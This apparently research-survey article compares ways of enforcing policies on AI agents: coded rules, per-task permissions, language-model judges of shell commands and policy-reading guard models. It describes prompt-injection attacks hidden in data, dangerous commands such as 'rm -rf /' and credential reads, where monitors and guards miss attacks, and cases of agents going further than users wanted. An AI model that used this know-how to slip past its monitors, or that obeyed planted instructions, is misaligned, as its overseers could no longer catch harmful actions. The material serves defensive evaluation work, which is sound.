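| Medical, manipulative users, own web requests | GPT-5 | 78% | Not measured |
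| Medical, manipulative users, eight tools | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured |

With the checks on, no run broke a coded rule. This was guaranteed, because the same code blocks violations and counts them. The result doesn't cover the nine airline rules that couldn't be coded. In the medical test, Hong and colleagues coded only 23 of the 34 enforceable rules. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge they didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. An agent could therefore order a drug in the wrong units and still count as safe.

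CAR-bench's own policy score is more informative because the study's checks don't determine it. The score, which relies partly on a language model's judgement, rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

Task success rose in all five comparisons, but the gain was statistically significant in only two, the in-car test and the medical test with eight tools. GPT-5 completed just one more of the 50 airline tasks. These results are decent evidence that the checks don't reduce task success much, and weaker evidence that they improve it.

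Both models are also old now. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the airline violations from 52% to 20% (with another 10% of GPT-5's runs unclear), so the checks may prevent fewer violations with a current model. Matveev ran the same in-car code with GPT-5.5 and with gpt-oss-120b, an open model. Each passed 60% of 30 hidden tasks on all three attempts. The code works with a stronger model, but Matveev didn't run GPT-5.5 without the coded policies, so the result doesn't show how much they helped.

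### Does giving a reason help?

Hong and colleagues suggest that success rose because a refusal that gives a reason lets the agent try something else before it finishes with the wrong result. Sankar and colleagues tested this more directly with five Qwen models on the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-Bench. They wrote the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that their software applies the rules exactly as written. They did not prove that the rules match the company's policy.

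Without checks, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, compared with none when the checks were on. When the checks refused a call without explanation, task success fell significantly, from 72.7% to 68.9%. When the refusal also included the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from the result without checks.

When agents were given a reason for a refusal, they later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the refused actions, compared with 5.5% when they weren't. The rate should be fairly low, partly because many of those actions should never go ahead. But giving reasons recovered only some of the lost success, so the gains that Hong and colleagues measured may not carry over to other models.

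### Scoring with a separate set of rules

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used one set of rules to block tool calls and a separate, hand-written set to score the calls that went through, so a zero violation rate was not guaranteed. Their agent ran on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Among calls that changed data, the violation rate fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks.

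Most of the remaining violations came from gaps in the blocking rules. In the retail tasks, 21 of the 40 were violations of two rules missing from the blocking set, one on where a refund may go and the other on exchanging an item for itself. Task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6% in the airline tasks and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% in the retail tasks, though neither change was statistically significant for a single attempt.

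The scores also depend on how one reads the policy's requirement that customers confirm a change before the agent makes it. The unchecked airline agent's violation rate is 66.3% if each change needs its own "yes", but 36.8% if one "yes" can cover several changes announced together. An engineer who codes the rule has to choose one reading, whereas a rule in a prompt leaves that choice to the model each time.

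Yu and colleagues had a language model draft the blocking rules from the written policy, which saved work but introduced errors. Of 79 draft airline rules, 29 had structural defects, as did 7 of 53 for retail. One retail draft blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that log customers in, so no conversation could have proceeded. Software found these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools, then repaired or rejected the defective rules.

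That comparison can't catch a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the draft rule forbade payment requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rule over old conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

### One rule language in three domains

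The checks described so far were each built for one kind of agent. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses a single rule language for code-running agents, household robots and self-driving cars. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response, which can be to stop, ask the user, take a preset action or have the model reconsider.

For example, the "pour" event triggers one of the robot's rules, which checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet and stops the robot if it isn't. The robot can water a houseplant but can't pour water on a laptop.

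| Agent | Hand-written rules | Risky test cases | Result with hand-written rules | Result with rules written by OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs code | 25 | 750 | Flagged over 90% of unsafe programs | Flagged 87% |
| Household robot | 12 | 250 | No hazardous task completed | Caught 71% of hazards |
| Self-driving car | 6 | 8 | No violation in any scenario | No violation in 5 of 8 |

The rules only slightly reduced the robot's success on safe tasks, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Without them, it completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The code agent's rules were less precise. The 90% figure appears to leave out two kinds of bug that the agent was asked to write but didn't. In the other categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, harmless.

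The paper overstates how well the rules that o1 wrote for the robot work. Wang and colleagues give 95.56% both as the rules' precision, which is the share of stops that were justified, and as the share of risky cases stopped. But they also report a recall of 70.96%, so the rules missed about 29% of the hazards. Some of o1's rules were too broad, such as one that banned pouring altogether. Others were too narrow, such as a speed limit for fog and rain that applied only in the fast lane.

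The language's rule structure worked in all three domains, and connecting it to a new agent mainly requires hooks into the agent's decisions. The rules themselves did not transfer, because their events and conditions are specific to one domain. For example, a list of things that may get wet is irrelevant to driving. Reuse also varied within domains. One pouring rule covered 96 of the robot's risky cases, while the six driving rules covered eight scenarios between them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of risk still need new rules.

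A rule written in a common language can still be a poor one. For example, the hand-written collision rule for cars takes effect when the vehicle ahead is less than 10 metres away, whatever the speed, but at 72 km/h the RSS formula typically requires a gap of 24 metres or more.

### Permissions for each task

If nobody can list the rules for a general-purpose agent in advance, one crude alternative is to let it read data but not change anything. Sankar and colleagues tested this on DTap, using one policy template for seven applications. Direct attacks fell from succeeding in 57.9% of runs to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents worked as well as before only in telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely change data.

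*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write a list of permitted tool calls for each task. Suppose Alice asks an agent to summarise her email and post the summary to her on Slack. The list allows Slack messages to Alice and no outgoing email, so if the agent follows a malicious message and tries to forward her inbox to a stranger, ordinary code blocks it. The model can propose changes to the list as the agent learns more. A solver checks each change, and any that would permit something new needs approval.

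On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary work, even though the researchers used the least cautious setting and automatically approved every expansion.

The enforcement code is generic, but the model still needs task-specific information to write the rules. Yu and colleagues reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with Gemma 4, and 5.6% of attacks succeeded. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks occurred in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The user hadn't named the payee's account, so the model had no basis for a rule restricting payments to that account.

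A fixed banking rule did better here. It allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or already paid, and no money reached the attacker's account. Yu and colleagues wrote the rule themselves, since AgentDojo has none, so the comparison may favour their system. The rule also refused a legitimate bill from a new payee. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made a payment that the attacker had requested, which the rule allowed because the user had paid the recipient before.

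## Written rules against a language-model judge on computer commands

Engineers can build checks into the airline agent's few tools, but a coding agent often has a shell, a text interface through which it can run almost any command on a computer. For such an agent, a developer can instead check the text of each command before it runs. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compared hand-written rules that search for dangerous patterns with general-purpose language models that act as judges, testing both on shell, cloud and other tool commands.

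AgentTrust can allow an action, allow it with a warning, hold it for a person to review, or block it. Its rules, about 170 in all, first undo common disguises, such as a command hidden in a variable, and then look for known patterns. A language-model judge gets the same action and returns a verdict with a confidence score.

### Danger in the text and danger in the circumstances

Yang divides threats into two types. One type can be recognized from a fixed string, such as `rm -rf /`. This command tries to delete everything on the machine, and ordinary work almost never calls for it, so a rule can block the string.

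Other threats depend on intent, destination or content. The command `curl -T report.zip`, followed by an address, uploads a file. The agent may be delivering finished work if the address belongs to the company, or leaking data if it belongs to a stranger. A list of approved addresses would separate these two uploads, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from having the agent send stolen passwords to the company's own approved storage, in a folder the attacker can read.

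Yang's hardest example is `kubectl get secret`, which retrieves stored credentials from a cluster of servers. An engineer fixing a fault could type exactly the same command as someone stealing the credentials.

### Familiar and unfamiliar commands

The main comparison uses two sets of labelled actions. The independent set has 630 actions, of which 344 should be blocked, 98 should get a warning and 188 should be allowed. The held-out set has 189, of which 87 should be blocked, 44 should get a warning and 58 should be allowed. It concentrates on areas such as cloud accounts, databases and software packages.

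Accuracy is the share of actions that get exactly the right verdict. A false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on a harmless action, so it includes warnings that don't stop anything. A miss is a dangerous action that goes ahead, with or without a warning.

| Checker | Independent set: accuracy | False alarms | Misses | Held-out set: accuracy | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
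| Rules | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.7% | 1.1% | 7.8% | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 19.7% | 1.7% | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 75.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek | 87.1% | 1.6% | 8.1% | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Rules plus gated Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 2.1% | 0.9% | – | – | – |

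On the independent set, the rules were more accurate than any judge alone, and combining the rules with a judge was more accurate still. In the combined system, the rules decide first. The judge can only make their verdict stricter, and only if its confidence passes a threshold. This cut misses from 21 to 3 without adding false alarms. The threshold matters because an earlier version that consulted the judge on every action the rules hadn't blocked raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0%. Yang set the thresholds by hand and reports the best result for each set, so a company choosing a threshold in advance might do slightly worse.

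The independent set is also not fully independent of the rules. Yang acknowledges in the first *AgentTrust* report (May 2026) that the developers had patched the rules before this test. When an action exposed a missing rule, they added the rule and kept the action in the set. The effect may be small, because when Yang reran the unpatched rules for *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026), one dangerous action accounted for the difference in that study's results.

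The ranking reversed on the held-out set. The rules missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 13 of the 58 harmless ones. Three judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%, although Yang counts four in the summary. Haiku and DeepSeek scored lower, but still well above the rules. Adding a judge to the rules gave about 78%, worse than a strong judge alone, because the rules' false alarms remained. The better design therefore depends on how closely the agent's commands resemble those the rules were written for, which a company may not know in advance.

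GPT-5.5's low miss rates depend on counting a referral to a person as a catch. Yang found that it missed 1.4% of the 560 dangerous actions in these two sets and a third used for tuning, or 9.8% if referrals don't count as catches. People may not reliably reject the dangerous actions referred to them. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers reviewed commands during a coding session, and only 13.6% rejected a clearly dangerous one. Someone who gets only a few referrals a day might pay more attention.

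### An attempt to rescue the rules

To test whether more rules would help, Yang wrote an extra pack for cloud services, server clusters and automated software builds, using separate development data. Held-out accuracy rose from 48.1% to 56.1%, and misses fell from 46 to 29.

The pack helped most with cloud credentials, where accuracy rose from 40% to 70%. Accuracy did not change in three categories that Yang classes as intent-dependent: databases (29%), software packages (50%) and monitoring tools (59%). Opus scored 86%, 80% and 78% on these.

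However, accuracy improved in two other categories that Yang puts in the intent-dependent group, from 52% to 65% on outgoing network traffic and from 36% to 48% on software build systems. The pack caught 17 additional dangerous actions without raising the false-alarm rate, although Yang argues that a rule broad enough to catch an intent-dependent attack must also flag its harmless counterpart. These figures are rough because each category averages about 24 actions, but they don't show a clear boundary between what rules can and can't do.

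The pack would have added nothing to a system that already had a judge, because each of the four judges in the October study caught all 17 of those actions.

### Which rules the limit applies to

Yang calls the limit structural, meaning that more rules can't overcome it. This is true for two identical `kubectl` commands if the rule gets only the text, but a judge that gets only the text can't tell the engineer from the thief either. Opus gave the right verdict on every held-out action involving cloud credentials, so that category almost certainly contained no identical commands with opposite labels. The judges were probably using clues in the actions that Yang's patterns didn't cover, such as an odd host name or file path. The held-out test is good evidence that judges interpret commands better than these patterns do, but it is weak evidence about how judges handle identical pairs.

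Rules can also use information beyond the command. For each of Yang's five pairs, some extra fact would let ordinary code tell the two versions apart in many cases, but not all.

| Harmless or harmful version | Information that could separate them | When the rule would still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Send usage figures to the team's server, or credentials to a stranger's | List of approved servers | The attacker uses an approved server |
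| Upload a software build, or stolen passwords, to approved storage | Record of which files the data came from | The passwords came from a file nobody marked as secret |
| Read 100 database rows, or copy out a whole table | What the agent's database account may do | The agent's normal work includes exports |
| Read a stored credential to fix a fault, or to steal it | Which credentials the task requires | An attacker takes over a task that requires that credential |
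| Install a real package, or a malicious imitation | List of packages the project already uses | The task requires a new package |

A list of approved addresses can't stop the misuse of an approved destination, but other kinds of rules can. A rule that stops any data read from a password file from leaving the machine would block the theft whatever the destination. FIDES, a system Yang cites, works roughly this way. It tracks untrusted or sensitive data and applies fixed rules to it.

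Pushing code to a repository can be routine or can leak code, depending on who can read the repository. Anthropic now has the checker for its coding agent look up whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The checker's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, mainly because Anthropic added facts of this kind. The checker is a language model, but a coded rule could use the same lookup.

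Rules about what a task permits have the same problem Progent had when users didn't name the account to pay. *ActGov* (2026) notes that an agent often has to take the target of an action from outside data, which may also contain an attacker's instructions.

### Rules that use a command's structure

A second comparison shows how much depends on what the rules can take into account. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for shell commands that works out what a command does and which files it would read or write. For example, it permits reading a file that names the operating system but flags a write to `/etc/profile`, whose contents run when a user logs in. Liu and colleagues tested it on 549 held-out commands and ensured that no template had commands in both the development and test data.

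| Checker | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 22 simple text patterns | 82.7% | 0.0% |
| Language-model judge (Qwen3-Coder-30B) | 32.7% | 11.3% |
| CARE's rules | 24.1% | 1.8% |
| CARE's rules without file locations | 47.3% | 1.5% |

Here the rules beat the judge on both error rates. The judge was a fairly small open model, so the result doesn't show that such rules would beat the judges in Yang's study. But the judge did better on commands that turn ordinary programs into attack tools, scoring 83.6 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms, against 67.8 for the rules. The two were level on disguised commands. On published exploit code, the 22 simple patterns beat both, because exploits tend to reuse stock destructive commands.

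Liu and colleagues also tried letting the judge settle borderline cases, so it could overrule a warning from the rules. This halved false alarms on ordinary commands. But among 600 attack commands written by a language model, the share that got through and ran successfully rose from 37.3% to 52.5%. The same model wrote the attacks and judged them, which may have made it too lenient. Yang's gated judge can't overrule a warning because it can only make a verdict stricter.

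### Turning verdicts into rules

Asking a strong model about every command is slow and expensive, so AgentTrust tries to turn its judge's verdicts into rules. For example, the judge might block a command that writes to `/etc/ld.so.preload`, a file that makes Linux load extra code into other programs. Because the danger is visible in the file name, the system can turn that verdict into a pattern rule. The next time that string appears, the rule blocks the command without a call to the judge.

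This doesn't work when the danger depends on intent, because there is no fixed string to save. Yang tried storing past verdicts and reusing the one for the most similar action. On 98 intent-dependent actions, this was right about 58% of the time, roughly the same as always giving the most common verdict. The most similar action to a harmful upload is often a harmless upload to a different destination, so the system retrieves the wrong verdict. Neither using a neural measure of similarity nor reusing only the closest matches solved the problem.

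Showing the judge similar past cases and letting it decide afresh worked better. Accuracy on the 98 actions was 70% with no past cases and 72% with cases the judge had labelled itself, some of them wrongly. When the system stored a case only if two judges agreed on it, accuracy rose to 84%. Some of that gain is probably noise, because Yang got only 79% with correct labels, which should have given the highest accuracy. *SHE* (2026) handles look-alikes differently, by storing blocked and allowed cases together in one record of where the boundary between them lies.

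Agreement between two judges is also a weaker check than it sounds. AgentTrust used Sonnet and Opus as its two judges. In the October study, which used mostly newer versions, both models missed 49 of the 560 dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 10. A mistake that both make goes into the memory as a confirmed case.

Yang simulated the whole learning process on 30 streams of 1,500 actions. The share of actions that needed a judge fell from 50% to 44%, and accuracy on intent-dependent actions rose from 71% to 80%. Overall accuracy rose only from 84% to 85%. The simulation replayed recorded verdicts and didn't run the judge on live traffic. The system never blocked a harmless action outright in the 45,000 simulated actions, but the streams repeated many actions because the study has only 1,119 distinct ones, 379 of them harmless. With no blocks among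 379 distinct harmless actions, the true rate of such blocks could still be nearly 1%.

### How far the results carry

All of AgentTrust's evidence comes from one author's project, including the rules, the judges' instructions and the data. A language model helped to write the held-out actions. An outside annotator relabelled them without seeing the original labels, but Yang then dropped the 31 of 224 actions on which the labels differed. The remaining cases were clearer, so real commands are probably harder to judge. Nobody was trying to get past the checkers in these tests. *Sapien* (2026) applies a stricter test. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and checks whether the rules permit any series of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

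The October study supports using rules and judges together. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both, about what would be expected if their errors were independent. Yang also ran both on 558 risky shell snippets from another team's benchmark. The rules failed to stop 431, and the three Claude judges failed to stop between 336 and 407. Counting warnings and referrals as failures makes these results look worse, but even so, the judges did far worse here than on Yang's own held-out set.

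*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports Anthropic's figures from real use of a language-model checker placed behind simple rules that let routine actions through. The checker stopped only 0.4% of 10,000 harmless tool calls by the company's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. The checker misinterpreted the user's words, which a rule that gets only the command would not have had.

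## Guard models with fixed categories and with supplied policies

The best judges of shell commands were large general-purpose models, but many companies instead use models trained specifically as guards. A guard with fixed categories learns a list of harms, such as violent crime and hate speech, during training and applies the same list wherever it runs. A policy-reading guard checks each conversation or action against the company's written policy, which it receives each time.

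*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent buying alcohol, which may be fine on a shopping website but forbidden in a company's purchasing system. A list of general harms can't distinguish the two cases, but a guard that reads policies could apply either rule without retraining. An airline, a shop and a hospital could all use the same trained model, with people at each writing their own domain-specific policies. AgentSpec divides the work in a similar way, but it uses ordinary software to apply the rules instead of having a model interpret them.

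Adding a policy to a guard's input doesn't guarantee that the guard will apply it. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard, a guard with fixed categories, keeps using those categories even when it receives a policy as context.

### Llama Guard on agent actions

Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024, is a widely used guard with fixed categories. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested it on 60 labelled tool calls, which included data leaks, hidden malicious instructions and destructive commands. The guard missed 15% of the violations and blocked 9% of the safe calls. On instructions from AgentDojo, it missed 46% of the attacks and blocked 10% of the ordinary requests.

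AgentDojo simulates an assistant with tools for banking, Slack, travel and office work, and hides malicious instructions in the data the assistant reads. The full test records whether the agent finishes the user's task and whether it does what the attacker wanted. Ray's test of Llama Guard gave the guard only the text of 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals, with no tool calls or surrounding conversation. With only 35 attacker goals, the 46% represents about 16 missed goals, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 62%.

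Text alone is also hard for a guard to judge, because an instruction to send money is routine if the user wrote it and an attack if it came from a hidden message. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases that differed only in where the instruction came from. A general model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 and rated both versions equally in the rest. A guard needs information about where an instruction came from and must be capable enough to use it.

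Llama Guard 3 seems to perform poorly even with more context. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave guards complete records of agent runs, averaging nine turns each. Llama Guard 3 caught 3.8% of the unsafe records, and its successor, Llama Guard 4, caught 30.9%.

### What the error rates mean for 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe, and Llama Guard 3 has the same error rates as on the AgentDojo instructions. Llama Guard 3 would miss 46 of the unsafe actions and block 990 (10%) of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 54 of its 1,044 blocks would be justified, so a person reviewing them would see about 18 false alarms for every unsafe action.

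The better rates from the 60 tool calls would still give 15 misses and 891 false blocks. At the AgentDojo miss rate, the false-block rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5% for half of all blocks to be justified.

### The limit on any guard

A company might hope to fix this by changing the guard's threshold or adding a second guard. Ray's main result for fallible guards shows how far that can go. Let I be the information a guard has before an action runs. For any miss rate the company will accept, there is a lowest possible false-block rate. A guard achieves it by blocking whenever the likelihood ratio

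P(I | unsafe) / P(I | safe)

is above a threshold, with a random choice for cases exactly at the threshold. This applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933. No other rule or combination of guards can do better with the same information.

Suppose a guard can tell apart only three kinds of request.

| Request | Share of unsafe actions | Share of safe actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
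| Delete all records | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Pay a new account | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Summarise a page | 10% | 89% | 0.11 |

Blocking only deletions gives a miss rate of 50% and a false-block rate of 1%. Blocking payments as well lowers the miss rate to 10% but raises the false-block rate to 11%. Blocking all deletions and a random half of the payments gives a miss rate of 30% and a false-block rate of 6%. To do better, a guard needs more information, such as whether the user named the account. By stating what counts as unsafe, a written policy can bring a real guard closer to the best rates possible with the information it has, but the policy doesn't show who wrote an instruction.

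The theorem assumes a single decision about one action that is either a violation or not, and that the guard's decisions don't affect the information it receives. The second assumption fails when an agent reacts to being blocked. Ray ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with a 3-billion-parameter model as the guard. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the guard blocked 78% of all tool calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a matched rerun of 389 episodes, five attacks succeeded only with the guard on, because a block had changed what the agent did next.

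A company can also use labelled violations to set a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate below a target, provided that future violations resemble the labelled ones. Such a threshold can block many ordinary requests. With a 5% target on the AgentDojo instructions, all 23 models that Ray tested had to block everything, because there were too few labelled attacks to justify a looser threshold. With a 10% target, one of the better models missed about 1% of attacks and blocked 78% of ordinary requests.

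Rules that software can check exactly, such as a daily cap on transfers, avoid this trade-off. Ray proves that a filter can enforce such a rule without errors if every violation becomes definite at a particular action. A filter can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it has to let the payment through before anyone knows whether the confirmation will come.

### Performance across eight domains

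*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on rules drawn from more than 150 real policy documents. The table gives the paper's F1 scores multiplied by 100. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged items that are unsafe and R is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags. For domains with several parts, the table shows only one part.

| Domain | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Granite Guardian (3B) | Best of 19 |
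|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 81.6 | 85.0 | 89.1 |
| Social media (messaging) | 61.2 | 71.1 | 76.8 |
| Finance | 49.6 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Law | 44.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Regulation (EU data protection) | 32.7 | 78.2 | 81.7 |
| Education | 28.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Human resources (service companies) | 27.4 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| Code generation | 13.8 | 63.8 | 64.0 |

Llama Guard 3 caught about 70% of the unsafe cybersecurity examples but only 7.5% of the unsafe coding examples, so a good result in one domain is weak evidence of a good result in another. Newer versions of Llama Guard aren't reliably better. On EU data protection, version 2 scored 64.4, version 3 scored 32.7 and version 4 scored 6.0. IBM's Granite Guardian performed much more evenly across domains, which suggests that a fixed-category guard can cover many domains if its training covers them.

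Language models wrote the examples, including a safe counterpart for each unsafe one, so real requests may be easier or harder to classify. A guard can also get a high F1 while wrongly blocking many safe requests. On an evenly split set, a guard that flagged everything would score about 67, higher than the best guard's score on code.

### Applying a supplied policy

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply a policy they have just been given. The test has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with a policy at three levels of difficulty. The model must list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks.

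The first level has about 16 rules per policy, and the model can judge each one separately. The second has about 29, including exceptions and extra conditions. In one example, a chatbot must normally explain that its guidance on using someone's public posts isn't legal advice. If the user is under deadline pressure, an exception waives that rule and instead requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers approve. The third level has about 33 rules rewritten in an invented vocabulary, so the model can't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

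| Level | Best score, whole policy | Safeguard-120B, whole policy | Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rules | 58.1% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Rules that depend on each other | 35.3% (GPT-5.5) | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Unfamiliar rule systems | 13.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 0.2% | 8.0% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an OpenAI guard model that reads a supplied policy, failed almost completely on whole policies with interacting rules but did far better when it judged one rule at a time. GPT-5.5 also improved on the second level, from 35.3% to 51.5%. However, the researchers had already gathered the relevant context for each rule, such as its exceptions. A company would have to do this itself and run the guard about 30 times per conversation.

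An exact match requires a model to judge every rule correctly, which gets harder as policies get longer. If a model judged each rule independently, GPT-5.5's scores of 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% would correspond to roughly 96%, 96% and 94% accuracy per rule. By this estimate, the longer list could explain the entire drop from the first level to the second. Interactions between rules still cause errors, since most models' errors on the second level mainly involved exceptions. The drop on the third level is better evidence that unfamiliar concepts are harder. A guard that only has to decide whether to block doesn't need the full list of broken rules, so its error rate could be much lower than these scores suggest. Stronger models have also been released since this test.

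### Does the guard use the rules?

A guard could give the right verdict by recognising content that usually breaks rules, without applying the policy it was given. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for this in *LPG* by rearranging the rules, which shouldn't change any verdict. The accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to read policies, fell from 81.65% to 74.23%. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a general model that reasons in writing before it answers, stayed at about 77%, although some of its individual verdicts changed.

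Another test used conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in 36% of cases, compared with 82% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. This is more serious than the sensitivity to order, because the main reason to use a guard that takes a supplied policy is that the rules are easy to change. If an airline drops its ban on refunding unused return legs, a guard like this may keep blocking those refunds.

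*LPG* trained a guard on varied and reordered policies, compressing most of the reasoning into ten internal steps to save time. The guard scored 72.2% on a test with shuffled and deleted rules, barely above DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%. Its lead was larger on another benchmark, 96.9% to 81.7%, but it had trained on examples from that benchmark. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports good results on rules absent from its training, so a guard can do well on new rules on average and still respond poorly when someone removes a rule.

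### One small guard for chat, actions and policies

A guard may also fail when the same harm reaches it in a different format. A request to leak private data could appear as a chat message or as a tool call deep in an agent's log. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to cover these formats with a single 0.6-billion-parameter model.

A language model rewrote 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations, logs of a single agent and logs of several agents working together. With the original prompts and responses, this made 8,482 training examples. The training rewards correct labels and makes the guard model's internal representations of the same case more similar across formats. It also penalises the guard model for being more confident than its results on the other versions of a case justify.

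The three tests below use formats or policies absent from UniGuard's training. ATBench contains agent logs, PolicyGuardBench pairs web agents' actions with written rules, and DynaBench supplies a policy with each conversation. The scores are F1.

| Guard | Built for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Chat | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B), UniGuard's starting point | Chat | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
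| AgentDoG (4B) | Agent logs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | Policies for web agents | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard (4B) | Written policies | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | All of these | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

UniGuard scored 45 points higher on average than its base model, and its scores on ordinary chat tests hardly changed. Pham and colleagues conclude that it generalises across formats. But 497 of ATBench's 1,000 records are unsafe, so a guard that flagged every record would score 66.4, the same as UniGuard. UniGuard may not flag every record, but its ATBench score is no evidence that it can tell safe records from unsafe ones. On PolicyGuardBench, where violations make up 42.4% of the full dataset, flagging everything would score about 59.5. UniGuard scores only five points more than that, and Llama Guard 3 scores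 the same.

The comparison with other guards is also uncertain. DynaGuard-4B scores 59.3 on PolicyGuardBench here and 77.0 in *LPG*, so a guard's setup can affect its score more than the choice of guard does.

UniGuard's confidence scores are more clearly useful. Pham and colleagues used development data to set a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of cases and refer the rest to a person or a stronger model. On the three new tests, it decided 73% to 78% of cases. Without the confidence training, it decided only 34% to 42%.

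Training on policies helped mainly with similar policies. When Pham and colleagues added examples based on PolicyGuardBench's training set to UniGuard's training data, the score on that benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3, while the other two scores rose by less than half a point. They do not claim that UniGuard will handle new domains, tools or policies.

### Writing and interpreting the policy

Supplying the policy at run time solves part of the transfer problem, since a company can state a new rule without collecting examples and retraining. But the result then depends on how clearly people write the rule, because even a better guard can't determine what an ambiguous rule was supposed to mean. When Wen and colleagues had people relabel 287 pairs of policies and agent actions, the new labels agreed with the benchmark's in 89.8% of cases. Most disagreements involved ambiguous policies or actions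 that required domain knowledge.

A language model can misapply a policy even when its rules are clear. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) tested an agent that could operate a lock under a policy with seven conditions. When a separate language model checked each request against the full policy, an average of 18% of attacks succeeded across the six models tested, with rates from 2% to 48%. One of the six also rejected 40% of legitimate requests. The models often accepted values that nearly matched what a condition required. A check written in code let no attacks through.

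More training can improve how a guard interprets a supplied policy, but it brings back some of the work that supplying a policy was meant to avoid. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained guards on simulated tool calls from 698 scenarios across ten families of policies. On separate test scenarios, adding the trained guard cut attack success by 40% to 44% compared with only putting the policy in the agent's prompt. The guard also rejected fewer legitimate actions. To get a similar benefit for a new kind of policy, a company might have to build and label new scenarios.

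So far, supplying a guard model with a policy has moved most of the difficulty into writing and interpreting that policy. Companies can reduce this difficulty by giving the guard only the rules that code can't enforce. They can also test each of those rules on cases that break only that rule, then delete the rule and check that the guard's verdict changes.
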